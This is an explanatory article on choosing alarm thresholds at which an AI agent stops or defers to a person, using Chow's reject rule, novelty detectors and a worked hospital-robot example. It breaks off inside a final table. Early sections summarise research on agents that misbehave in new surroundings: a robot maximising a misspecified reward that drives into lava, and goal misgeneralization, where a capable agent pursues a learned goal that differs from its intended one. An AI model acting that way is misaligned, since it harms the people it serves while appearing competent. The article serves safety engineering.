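# When an AI agent should stop or defer: setting alarm thresholds from the costs of error

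## What a stopping threshold decides

A stopping threshold is a cut-off on a warning score. An AI agent, such as a delivery robot or a program that operates other software, computes the score before it acts. If the score is above the threshold, the agent stops and either waits or passes the decision to someone else. Otherwise, it acts as usual. One such score is a novelty score, which rises as the agent's situation (its *state*) looks less like those in its training and testing.

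A stopping threshold sets the balance between two kinds of mistake. If it is low, the agent often halts in ordinary states it would have handled well, and if it is high, the agent continues through strange states where it may do damage. These mistakes are rarely equally bad, and strange states are usually rare, so a sensible threshold depends on how bad each mistake is and how often strange states occur, as well as on how well the score separates them from ordinary ones.

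### Why a reward can mislead in a new place

Many agents choose their actions by maximising a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or course of action. A designer writes this function with particular surroundings in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She trains a classifier to tell grass from dirt, then writes a reward function that favours quick routes and penalises grass. When the robot is in use, it encounters lava, which the classifier wasn't trained to recognise. The classifier's output is meaningless, the reward function turns that output into an arbitrary number, and the robot may drive straight into the lava.

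The reward in the model is a weighted sum of features of the route, such as how much grass it crosses. If no training route crosses lava, the lava feature is zero on all of them, so its weight has no effect on the reward. Alice could have set that weight to −100 or to +5 and seen the same behaviour in every test. The lava weight is therefore no evidence of what she wants the robot to do about lava.

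Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built an agent that takes this into account. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, considers the other reward functions that would have led to equally good behaviour in training, and plans for the worst of them. They tested it on simulated grid maps, with no lava in training and lava covering 5% of the test map. The agent avoided the lava, while an agent maximising the written reward drove through it. The protection was weaker when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that, however it is tuned, an agent that avoids whatever its designer never considered will also avoid good things, such as "a giant pot of gold".

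An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how an agent that learns by trial and error can pick up a goal that only coincided with the reward during training. In new surroundings, where the goal and the reward differ, the agent still steers skilfully around obstacles but heads for the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition to other kinds of learning and adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the task its designers intended. This failure gives a bystander less warning than plain incompetence does, and it may be worse, because a capable agent can reach states that an incompetent one never would.

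In all these cases, the agent's estimate of how well things are going fails exactly where the surroundings have changed. That is the argument for a check that compares the present state with past states and does not use the reward.

### What the score measures

A novelty detector learns from records of normal operation and then scores each new moment. Some detectors measure how far the state is from the average normal state. Others predict what should follow the agent's last action and measure how much the outcome differs from the prediction. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for such detectors, describes the detectors' purpose as letting an agent defer, intervene or revert to a safe controller. It also points out that an agent's actions help determine which states it meets next, a complication that image classifiers do not face. A robot that acts on a misreading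 may end up in even less familiar states.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as novel, or *out-of-distribution*, for an AI agent. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) propose a definition based on transitions, the steps from one state to the next. A transition is out-of-distribution if its probability in use differs from its probability in training. By that definition, a robot whose wheels slip in a familiar corridor has met something new even if every camera image looks normal, and a detector that examined only the images would not flag it.

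Novelty is also different from ambiguity. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, treats them as separate reasons for declining. A case is ambiguous when it is of a known kind but the right answer is unclear, perhaps because the same inputs can lead to different outcomes or because the model is too simple to capture the pattern. More training data may not help with ambiguous cases. A case is novel when it differs too much from the training data, for example because a sensor has broken, conditions have drifted, or nobody thought to include anything like it.

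Suppose a hospital robot meets a nurse holding a door. Even with a thousand such encounters in its training data, the robot may have no way to tell whether she means to let it through. This state is ambiguous but may well have a low novelty score, whereas a corridor under two centimetres of water is a novel state.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that separates ambiguous cases from novel ones when a question has two possible answers. It pairs the new case with each answer, measures how unusual each pair looks compared with earlier examples, and rejects answers that look too unusual. If one answer remains, the system gives it. If both remain, the case is ambiguous, and if neither does, it is novel. Someone still has to choose the cut-off for "too unusual", which affects how many cases fall into each group.

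A novelty detector only compares a state with the training data, so an engineer can add one to an existing agent without changing how the agent makes decisions. For the same reason, it gives no protection against the nurse at the door. A classifier's confidence can't replace a novelty detector because, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain, a model that learns only the boundary between classes has no information about whether a new case resembles its training data.

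### Stopping and deferring

An agent can halt by stopping or by deferring. It *stops* when it ceases to act and no one else takes the decision, for example when it waits or shuts down. It *defers* when it hands the decision to someone else, usually a person. The consequences of stopping depend on what happens while the agent is inactive. For example, a robot that freezes in front of a lift may hold up a patient. The consequences of deferring also depend on how good the other decision-maker is.

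Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, study deferral with two learned functions, a classifier that answers and a rejector that chooses whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The expert's errors count against the combined system just as the classifier's do, so deferring gains nothing when the expert will also get the case wrong. But *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) points out that the expert will probably have knowledge that the classifier lacks, and can then outperform even the best possible classifier. For example, a ward nurse may have heard about the burst pipe.

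When every deferral carries the same penalty, the problem reduces to an older one, which *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) identifies as rejection learning, or selective classification. The system either answers or incurs the penalty. This simplification leaves out what happens after a rejection. *Learning To Help* (2024) observes that earlier papers seldom considered this, and that work in the field either treats abstention as one more label or passes the case to a perfect oracle or human expert. A fixed penalty is still the right place to start, because it leaves only one quantity to choose.

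### A hospital robot and its four outcomes

Suppose a robot carries medicines and linen around a hospital day and night. Once a minute, it computes a novelty score and compares it with the threshold. The state is either familiar or novel, and the robot either acts or halts, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Familiar state | Novel state |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot acts** | Normal operation | Unflagged novel state (miss) |
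| **Robot halts** | Needless halt (false alarm) | Warranted halt (detection) |

The *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of familiar states in which the robot halts. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of novel states in which it halts, and the *miss rate*, 1 − *d*, is the share of novel states in which it acts. Each of these rates describes how the detector and its threshold perform on one kind of state. The *base rate*, *b*, separately measures how often novel states occur.

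In this example, scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 in familiar states and 2 in novel ones. One state in 1,000 is novel. The two curves overlap, so no threshold separates the states cleanly. Real novelties also vary more than a single curve suggests. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. The best detected noisy sensors almost perfectly, but none did much better than chance on a fault that altered the lander's motion only when it fired its main engine.

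The person who answers the robot's calls cares about another number, *precision*: the share of halts that were warranted. It mixes the detector's rates with the base rate:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

At a threshold of 2, the robot detects half of all novel states and halts in 2.3% of familiar ones. There are 999 familiar states for every novel one, so the share of halts that are warranted (the precision) is 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.0227), or about 2%. Over the 1,440 checks in a day, the operator can expect about 33 needless halts and less than one warranted halt.

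| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision | Needless halts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% | 0.2% | 719 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.5% | 228 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 2.2% | 33 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 10.5% | 2 |

Even at a threshold of 3, where the robot misses five in six novel states, about nine in ten halts are needless. A threshold with low precision can still be reasonable. If a miss does far more harm than a needless halt, dozens of needless halts may be acceptable for one detection.

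### The ROC curve

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, which radar engineers developed during the Second World War, plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. A useless score gives a straight diagonal, where the two rates are equal. A good score gives a curve that bows towards the corner where detection is complete and there are no false alarms. The curve shows the available trade-offs, but choosing between them also requires the costs of error and the base rate, which the curve does not include.

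Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen novel state scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hospital robot's AUROC is 0.92, which is respectable by current standards. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with faults injected a third of the way through each run, and reports average AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.96.

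The area is a poor guide to performance at any particular threshold. PEDM, an established detector in that comparison which scores errors in predicting the next state, had an area of 0.917, almost the same as the robot's. When set to detect 95% of anomalous moments, PEDM had a false-alarm rate of 22%, while the robot, with its bell curves, would have a rate of 36%. The PEDM figures are averages over many faults and environments, so they are only roughly comparable with the robot's. The best detector had a rate of 12.8%, which on the robot's schedule would still mean a needless halt roughly every eight minutes.

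Precision measured in a test carries over to a hospital even less well. Mittag and colleagues paired each score from a faulty run with one from a fault-free run at the same moment, so half the scores in their comparison were anomalous. With that mix, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 12.8% has a precision of 88%. In a hospital where one state in 1,000 is novel, the same two rates give a precision of 0.7%.

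### What the mistakes cost

The robot's costs are deliberately simple. Halting costs 1 unit, for one operator check, whether the state is familiar or novel. Acting costs nothing in a familiar state and an average of 200 units in a novel one. That average includes harmless surprises as well as spilled medicines and collisions. The operator's check always corrects any problem, so stopping and deferring are equivalent here.

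A robot needs no detector if it never halts or always halts. If it never halts, it incurs a cost only when it meets a novel state, so its expected cost per decision is 0.001 × 200 = 0.2. If it always halts, the cost is 1 per decision. Over a day, the totals are 288 units for never halting and 1,440 for always halting, which is five times as much, even though a miss has 200 times the cost of a halt. Which policy is better depends on how often novel states occur. If one state in 100 were novel, never halting would have an expected cost of 2 per decision, and always halting would still have a cost of 1.

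A perfect detector would halt only in novel states and cost 0.001 per decision. The robot's detector, which is far from perfect, is worth running only if some threshold brings the cost below 0.2. Chow's rule finds the threshold with the lowest cost.

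## Turning costs into a threshold: Chow's rule

Chow's rule comes from *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957), which considered machines that scan numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise make some characters ambiguous, so a machine that always gives its best guess will sometimes record the wrong number. Chow therefore added a *reject option*, which let the machine leave a character unread at a cost.

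Chow assigned a cost to each outcome, whether a correct reading, a rejection or a particular misreading. Reading a 4 as a 9 may be worse than reading it as an asterisk, presumably because a clerk would notice an asterisk in the middle of an amount. Under the *Bayes-risk criterion*, the machine makes the decision with the lowest expected cost, given what it has scanned. A later paper, *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, credits the cost-based model to a 1970 article by Chow, but Chow had already used these costs in 1957.

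### Deriving the rule

In the simplest version, a correct reading costs nothing, any error costs 1, and a rejection costs *c*. The machine works out the probability of each possible reading, and the most probable one has probability *p*. That reading is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of giving it is also 1 − *p*. Rejecting costs *c* whatever the character is. The machine should therefore reject when

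1 − *p* > *c*

Suppose an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.1. A smudged character is a 3 with probability 0.85 and an 8 with probability 0.15. Reading it as a 3 has an expected cost of 0.15, so the machine should reject it. If the probability of a 3 were 0.95, the expected cost would be 0.05, and the machine should read it as a 3.

A machine should never reject if the cost of rejection is above a certain limit. With two possible readings, the more probable one is wrong at most half the time, so the limit is 0.5. With ten numerals, the limit is 0.9.

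### The trade between errors and rejections

The rule is also useful to someone who can't quantify the harm of a rejection. Chow proved in 1957 that, for any given rejection rate, no other rule makes fewer errors. The rule rejects the characters most likely to be misread. Another rule with the same rejection rate would have to read some of those characters and reject safer ones instead, which can't reduce the number of errors.

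Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, went further and showed that the error rate follows directly from the way the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Let *t* be the highest chance of error that the machine accepts, *r*(*t*) the share of characters it then rejects, and *e*(*t*) the share it misreads. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, gives the relation as

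*e*(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *r*(*s*) d*s* − *t* · *r*(*t*)

Suppose that raising *t* from 0.10 to 0.11 makes the machine read 20 more characters in every 1,000. Each of those characters has a 10% to 11% chance of being misread, so the machine makes about two more errors. In general, reading a character at threshold *t* instead of rejecting it adds *t* errors on average and saves the rejection cost *c*. Raising the threshold reduces the total cost while *t* is below *c* and increases it after that, so the total cost is lowest at *t* = *c*, which is Chow's rule.

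It also follows that rejections have diminishing returns. Preventing one error takes two further rejections at a threshold of 0.5, but a hundred at a threshold of 0.01.

Because the relation involves only rejections, engineers can estimate a machine's error rate without knowing the right answers. In a 1972 paper reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Fukunaga and Kessell averaged the machine's own calculated chance of error over unlabelled cases. They showed that this estimate varies less from sample to sample than a count of actual mistakes. But the estimate depends on the machine's probabilities being right. When they had to estimate the underlying distributions from samples, the method underestimated the error rate.

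### From rejected characters to halts

The hospital robot only has to act or halt, not name the state it is in. Acting is like answering "familiar", which is wrong with probability *q*, the probability that the state is novel given its score. A miss costs the robot 200 times as much as a halt, so if a miss costs 1, a halt costs 0.005. By Chow's rule, the robot should halt when *q* exceeds 0.005.

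This shortcut works because the robot's costs are so simple. An agent whose needless and warranted halts have different costs needs a full table.

| | Familiar state | Novel state |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | *A*₀ (robot: 0) | *A*₁ (robot: 200) |
| **Agent halts** | *H*₀ (robot: 1) | *H*₁ (robot: 1) |

The expected cost of acting is (1 − *q*)*A*₀ + *qA*₁, and the expected cost of halting is (1 − *q*)*H*₀ + *qH*₁. Halting is cheaper when

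*q*(*A*₁ − *H*₁) > (1 − *q*)(*H*₀ − *A*₀)

The difference *H*₀ − *A*₀ is the extra cost of a needless halt, and *A*₁ − *H*₁ is the saving from a warranted one. Rearranging gives a threshold on the probability of novelty:

*q* > (*H*₀ − *A*₀) / [(*H*₀ − *A*₀) + (*A*₁ − *H*₁)]

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for any decision between two classes and points out that the four costs affect the decision only through this one number. Doubling all four costs, for example, leaves the threshold unchanged.

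The robot observes a score, so the last step is to turn the probability into a score. The *likelihood ratio*, *L*, is how much more probable a score is in a novel state than in a familiar one. Before the robot sees the score, the odds of novelty are *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. Bayes' theorem multiplies those odds by *L*, so *q*/(1 − *q*) = *L* · *b*/(1 − *b*). Substituting this into the inequality gives the alarm version of the rule. The agent should halt when

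*L* > [(1 − *b*)/*b*] × [(*H*₀ − *A*₀)/(*A*₁ − *H*₁)]

The first bracket is the odds against novelty. The second is the extra cost of a needless halt divided by the saving from a warranted one.

A threshold on *L* is equivalent to a threshold on the score only if *L* rises with the score. It does for the robot's two bell curves because they have the same width. If novel states had a much wider spread of scores, a very low score could also indicate novelty. For instance, a dead camera might produce an image so bland that it looks closer to the average than any real corridor does. The agent would then need to halt on very low scores as well as very high ones.

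### Filling in the table

Elkan requires that in each column of a sensible table, the wrong decision cost more than the right one. If halting in a familiar state cost no more than acting, the agent might as well always halt. If halting in a novel state cost no less than acting, perhaps because the flood would ruin the robot even if it stood still, the agent should never halt.

Costs are also easy to measure from inconsistent starting points. Elkan's example is a German loan dataset with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Unlike the 5, which is money lost, the 1 is profit the bank missed. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost.

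This mistake doesn't change the threshold, because only the difference between the two entries in each column matters. With either table, the bank should refuse when the probability of default exceeds one in six. But the mistake does distort comparisons between groups of customers. Elkan compares one customer of each of the four types with four customers who all borrow and repay. The bank is 8 units better off with the second group, but the faulty table gives a difference of 6.

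An inconsistency within a column is more serious. Suppose a hospital counts late medicines as a cost of halting in a novel state, but forgets that medicines also arrive late after a collision. The saving from a warranted halt will then look too small, and the hospital will set the threshold too high.

### The robot's best threshold

For the robot, the extra cost of a needless halt is 1 and the saving from a warranted one is 199, so it should halt when the probability of novelty exceeds 1/(1 + 199), or 0.005. The odds against novelty are 999 to 1, so the threshold on the likelihood ratio is 999/199, or about 5.0. With the robot's bell curves, the likelihood ratio at a score *s* is e^(2*s* − 2), which reaches 5.0 at a score of 1.81.

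| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost of halts | Cost of misses | Total cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.191 |
| **1.81** | **3.5%** | **42%** | **0.036** | **0.085** | **0.121** |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.023 | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 84.1% | 0.002 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| Never halts | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

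The best threshold, 1.81, cuts the cost by about 40% compared with never halting. Small errors in setting it hardly matter. A threshold of 2 raises the cost by only 0.002. Most of the remaining cost comes from misses, and changing the threshold to prevent them would add more cost in needless halts than it saved. With a perfect detector the cost would be 0.001, so the hospital has far more to gain from a better detector than from further adjustments to this one.

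At a threshold of 1.81, the operator can expect about 51 needless halts a day and less than one warranted halt. The alarm is still worth using, even though only about 1.6% of its halts are warranted. Each halt costs 1 unit, and a warranted halt saves the hospital an average of 200 units. The average halt therefore prevents 3.2 units of damage, more than three times what it costs.

The least useful halts determine the threshold. A halt at a score of 1.81 has a one in 200 chance of being warranted, so it just breaks even. Halts at higher scores are more likely to be warranted, which is why the average is 1.6% rather than 0.5%. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would add about 45 halts a day, of which only about one in 270 would be warranted. Those extra halts would cost more than they saved, even though the robot would catch more novel states.

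The threshold is too low if calls near it are warranted less than once in 200 times, or if a call actually costs more than 1 unit. An operator who complains that 98% of calls are pointless is right, but that isn't enough to show either.

### When costs differ from case to case

The 200 units are an average over everything the robot might be carrying. Elkan uses card payments to show why an average can be a poor guide. In his example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, but a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%, even though a payment just above that threshold is almost certainly legitimate.

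The best threshold also depends on the robot's cargo. If a miss cost 20 units with a load of linen and 2,000 with a load of chemotherapy drugs, the best thresholds would be 2.98 and 0.65 respectively. If the robot has a record of what it is carrying, it can keep the same detector and switch thresholds to match the load.

An agent may also have more than one way to halt. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers* (Hu, 2011) derives the rule for three decisions and two kinds of state, with a separate cost for each of the six outcomes. This gives two thresholds on the likelihood ratio, and the agent makes the middle decision when the ratio falls between them. Chow's rule is the special case in which all errors have the same cost and all rejections have the same cost.

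Suppose the robot could shut itself down as well as call the operator, and that a shutdown cost 5 units in a familiar state and nothing in a novel one. It should then call the operator when the probability of novelty is between 0.005 and 0.8, and shut down when it is higher. With this detector, the probability exceeds 0.8 only when the score is above about 5.15, which happens in fewer than one novel state in a thousand, so the robot would almost never shut down.

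### Getting the base rate wrong

Nobody knows exactly how often a robot will meet something new. The alarm rule multiplies the odds against novelty by the cost ratio, so a tenfold error in the base rate has almost the same effect as a tenfold error in the cost of a miss. Either error moves the robot's threshold by about 1.15.

If the designer assumes that one state in 10,000 is novel when the true rate is one in 1,000, the threshold will be 2.96 instead of 1.81. The cost per decision rises from 0.121 to 0.168, which is still below the 0.2 cost of never halting. If the designer assumes that one state in 100 is novel, the threshold will be 0.65. The robot then halts in about a quarter of familiar states, and the cost rises to 0.276, which is worse than never halting.

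Underestimating the base rate can also be the worse mistake. Suppose that one state in 100 is novel, but the designer assumes one in 1,000. The robot's cost is then 0.888 per decision, compared with 0.441 at the right threshold. The designer's excessive optimism adds 0.446 per decision, while the excessive caution in the previous example added 0.155.

A designer who is unsure which of two base rates is right should use their average, weighted by how likely each one is, because the expected cost of any threshold changes linearly with the base rate. If one in 100 and one in 1,000 are equally likely, the average is 0.0055 and the best threshold is 0.95. That is much closer to the threshold for the higher rate, because misses add so much to the expected cost when novel states are common.

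Errors also arise when the mix of states in a detector's training data differs from the mix it meets in use. Elkan shows how to correct the detector's probabilities for this. In terms of odds, the correction divides the detector's output by the odds of novelty in the training data and multiplies it by the odds in use. Suppose an engineer trains a detector on equal numbers of familiar and novel states, and it gives a new state an 80% probability of being novel, or odds of 4 to 1. In a hospital where one state in 1,000 is novel, the corrected odds are about 0.004 to 1, a probability of 0.4%, so the robot should act. On the detector's original scale, the robot should halt only above 83%.

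Elkan's correction relies on the strong assumption that only the mix of familiar and novel states has changed, and that each kind still looks the same as it did in training. This might be reasonable if the same robot moves to a quieter ward. It is harder to accept when the hospital opens a new wing, where the robot may meet kinds of novel states that were not in the training data.

### When the probabilities are wrong

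Chow assumed that the machine's probabilities were correct. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that if the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. They propose using a separate threshold for each class.

Suppose a machine is overconfident about 7s and underconfident about 1s. When it gives a 7 a probability of 95%, it is right only 85% of the time, and when it gives a 1 a probability of 85%, it is right 95% of the time. If a rejection costs 0.1, the machine should read characters that it has at least a 90% chance of getting right. But a single cut-off of 90% on its stated probabilities will make it read those 7s and reject those 1s, when it should do the opposite. A higher cut-off for 7s and a lower one for 1s would fix the problem.

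Fumera and colleagues report that their method had advantages over Chow's rule when they classified remote-sensing images from several sensors. According to Dalitz, they choose the thresholds that give the highest accuracy on accepted cases while keeping the rejection rate below a limit. The method can only correct errors that differ consistently between classes, and setting each additional threshold requires enough examples. For a robot, the equivalent might be separate thresholds for day and night, if the detector consistently overestimates novelty in low light.

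Separate thresholds do not solve the robot's main problem, which is that nobody can collect a representative sample of novel states. As Dalitz explains, an engineer can't simply add an "unknown" class to a classifier, because the training data contain no information about how that class is distributed. Chow's rule doesn't need such a class because it assumes that every character is one of a known set, but the alarm version does, because its likelihood ratio includes the probability of each score in a novel state. The robot's second bell curve, with its mean of 2, is therefore an assumption. Later rules for selective prediction address this by adding a separate term for novelty.

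Suppose the assumption is too optimistic, and novel states have an average score of 1. At a threshold of 1.81, the robot will miss 79% of them, and its cost will be 0.194 per decision instead of the expected 0.121, which is barely better than never halting. Even if the designer knew the true curve and moved the threshold to its best position, 2.11, the cost would fall only to 0.191. Most of the extra cost comes from having a weaker detector than the designer thinks, which the designer can't tell from the calculation.

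### Catastrophes and infinite costs

As the cost of a miss grows relative to the cost of an operator check, the rule's alarm threshold falls toward zero, and the agent defers even when an error is very unlikely. This is a reason to give even a catastrophe a finite cost. Some people would object, because it can seem indecent to set a miss that might kill a patient equal to some number of operator checks.

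| Cost of a miss | Probability at which the robot halts | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.81 | 3.5% | 42% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.65 | 26% | 8.9% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | −0.50 | 69% | 0.6% |
| 200,000 | 0.0005% | −1.65 | 95% | 0.01% |
| Infinite | 0% | None | 100% | 0% |

With an infinite cost, the robot should halt whenever there is any chance that the state is novel. The two bell curves overlap everywhere, so a state could be novel whatever its score, and the robot always halts. A better detector would help only if it could recognise some familiar states with certainty.

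An infinite cost also makes it impossible to compare imperfect policies. A robot that misses one novel state in a million and a robot that misses half of them both have an infinite expected cost, though a hospital would prefer the first. A very large finite cost preserves that preference, but the table shows that at 200,000 units per miss, a robot with this detector would spend nearly all its time waiting for the operator. The hospital might reasonably decide not to use it for dangerous loads.

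Permanent halting is the best policy only if halting is safe. A robot that freezes in a doorway during a fire could also cause a death. If that outcome is infinitely bad too, and has any chance of occurring, acting and halting both have an infinite expected cost, and the rule doesn't determine which is better. Halting therefore needs a finite cost that includes whatever may go wrong while the robot is standing still.

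## Pricing the fallback and the false alarms it allows

In the hospital example, a halt has a cost of 1 unit, which covers one operator check. A real halt costs more, because the robot's work stops, people may have to wait behind it, and the place where it stops may be dangerous. The alarm threshold depends on how the extra cost of a needless halt compares with the saving from a warranted one, so a designer who leaves out some of these costs will set the threshold too low, and the alarm will go off too often.

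### What a halt costs

The operator's time is the easiest part to price. If a check takes two minutes and an operator costs 30 units an hour, a check costs 1 unit on average. But on a quiet night, the hospital pays the operator whether or not the robot calls, so one more call costs almost nothing. At a busy time, one more call keeps other robots waiting, and its cost depends on what goes wrong while they wait.

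Lost work is the value that the delay destroys, which is usually far less than the value of the delivery. Linen delivered two minutes late is just as useful, but a late drug may hold up an operation.

Delays to other people are easy to leave out of the calculation because the agent's operator doesn't bear them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that fire crews and other first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising driverless cars. A company that counts only its own costs will choose a lower threshold than the city would.

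The fallback can also cause accidents, as when a robot stops suddenly and a porter walks into it. The designer needs to estimate this danger separately for familiar and novel states, since stopping in a corridor is very different from stopping in a flood.

Finally, frequent false alarms may teach people to ignore real ones. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts come during normal procedures with no risk of collision. They expect the alerts to become too frequent to be useful as aircraft fly closer together. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable*,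 Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) made pilots' trust a design goal and counted the alerts most likely to confuse pilots, such as those that reverse an earlier instruction. Counting these alerts is easier than measuring distrust, but it doesn't show how much harm distrust does.

The harm from needless calls that make operators more likely to dismiss warranted ones can still be roughly estimated. At a threshold of 1.81, the hospital robot makes about 0.83 warranted calls a day, each preventing 200 units of damage, for a total of 166 units a day. If ten more needless calls a day made operators one percentage point more likely to dismiss a warranted call, they would add about 1.7 units of damage a day, or 0.17 per needless call. The one percentage point is a guess, but leaving this effect out is equivalent to assuming it is zero.

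| Part of the cost | Assumption | Cost per halt |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's time | Two minutes at 30 units an hour | 1.0 |
| Lost work | Two minutes at 6 units an hour | 0.2 |
| Delay to others | One halt in 20 blocks a lift, at a cost of 6 units | 0.3 |
| Danger of stopping | One halt in 1,000 causes an accident that costs 100 units | 0.1 |
| Ignored alarms | Ten more calls a day raise dismissals by one percentage point | 0.2 |
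| **Total** | | **1.8** |

The extra items are each small, but together they nearly double the price of a halt. This raises the best threshold from 1.81 to 2.10 and cuts the false-alarm rate by about half, from 3.5% to 1.8%. The next examples use a price of 1 again so that they can be compared with the earlier ones.

### From a price to a false-alarm rate

The table shows the results of the alarm rule for three different losses from a halt. The detector, the base rate and the 200-unit loss from a miss stay the same.

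| Cost of a halt | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Needless halts per day | Total cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 26% | 9% | 370 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 3.5% | 42% | 51 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 2.98 | 0.14% | 84% | 2 | 0.183 |

The robot used the first threshold for chemotherapy drugs and the last for linen. Cutting the loss from a halt to a tenth has the same effect on the threshold as multiplying the loss from a miss by ten.

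If a halt costs 0.1, a false-alarm rate of 26% is the right one, although most people would assume that such an alarm was broken. The robot's total cost is then about a third of what it is when a halt costs 1. If a halt costs 10, the robot should miss five out of six novel states, and the alarm lowers the total cost by only about 8% compared with never halting.

A tenfold error in the assumed cost of a halt does about as much harm as the tenfold error in the base rate considered earlier. If a halt costs 1 and the designer assumes 0.1, the alarm is worse than never halting, but if the designer assumes 10, it is still better. In this example, it is therefore safer to overestimate the cost of a halt than to underestimate it.

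A limit on false alarms also implies a cost for each one. A ward manager who accepts at most two needless halts a day has in effect set the cost of each at about 10 units. If she thinks a halt only takes two minutes of the operator's time, her limit is too strict. If she insists on the limit anyway, she may have noticed a cost that the designer left out.

### Slowing down first

An agent should have a minimally disruptive fallback to try first, because such a fallback justifies a sensitive alarm. A robot that slows to walking pace for a minute loses very little if the state turns out to be familiar.

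Cheap fallbacks usually give less protection, however. Let *c* be the price of the fallback, *e* the share of the damage it prevents, and *q* the probability that the state is novel. In the robot's case, acting has an expected cost of 200*q*, and the fallback has an expected cost of *c* + 200(1 − *e*)*q*. The fallback is cheaper when

*q* > *c* / (200*e*)

If slowing down costs 0.1 and prevents half of the damage, the robot should slow down when *q* exceeds 0.001. This threshold equals the base rate of novelty, so the robot should slow down whenever its score is above 1, because a score above 1 means novelty is more likely than usual.

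A robot that could only slow down would cost 0.132 per decision, slightly more than the 0.121 for a robot that could only call the operator. A robot that could do both would cost less than either. Slowing down costs 0.1 + 100*q* and calling costs 1, so calling becomes cheaper when *q* exceeds 0.009, which corresponds to a score of 2.10.

| Score | Response | Share of familiar states | Share of novel states |
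|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.00 | Carry on | 84% | 16% |
| 1.00 to 2.10 | Slow down | 14% | 38% |
| Above 2.10 | Call the operator | 1.8% | 46% |

The cost falls to 0.102 per decision. The robot slows down needlessly about 200 times a day, but it makes about 25 needless calls instead of 51 and continues at full speed in 16% of novel states instead of 42%. If calling were the only fallback, the hospital could not make the alarm more sensitive and also reduce needless calls to the operator.

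These gains depend on slowdowns causing little disruption. If a slow robot made nurses late or held up the robots behind it, the price of slowing down would soon exceed 0.1.

### When halting is dangerous

So far, a full halt has prevented all the damage. Suppose instead that it costs *c* in any state and that, in a novel state, it is also followed by *m* units of damage on average. The robot may be standing in rising water, or it may be blocking a fire exit. By the earlier formula, if acting costs nothing in a familiar state and *A*₁ in a novel one, the agent should halt when

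*q* > *c* / (*A*₁ − *m*)

As *m* grows, the agent needs stronger evidence of novelty before it halts. When *m* reaches *A*₁ − *c* (199 units for the robot), the right-hand side reaches 1, and halting is no longer worthwhile even if the agent is certain that the state is novel.

| Damage after halting in a novel state | Probability at which the robot halts | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Total cost per decision |
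|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.81 | 3.5% | 42% | 0.121 |
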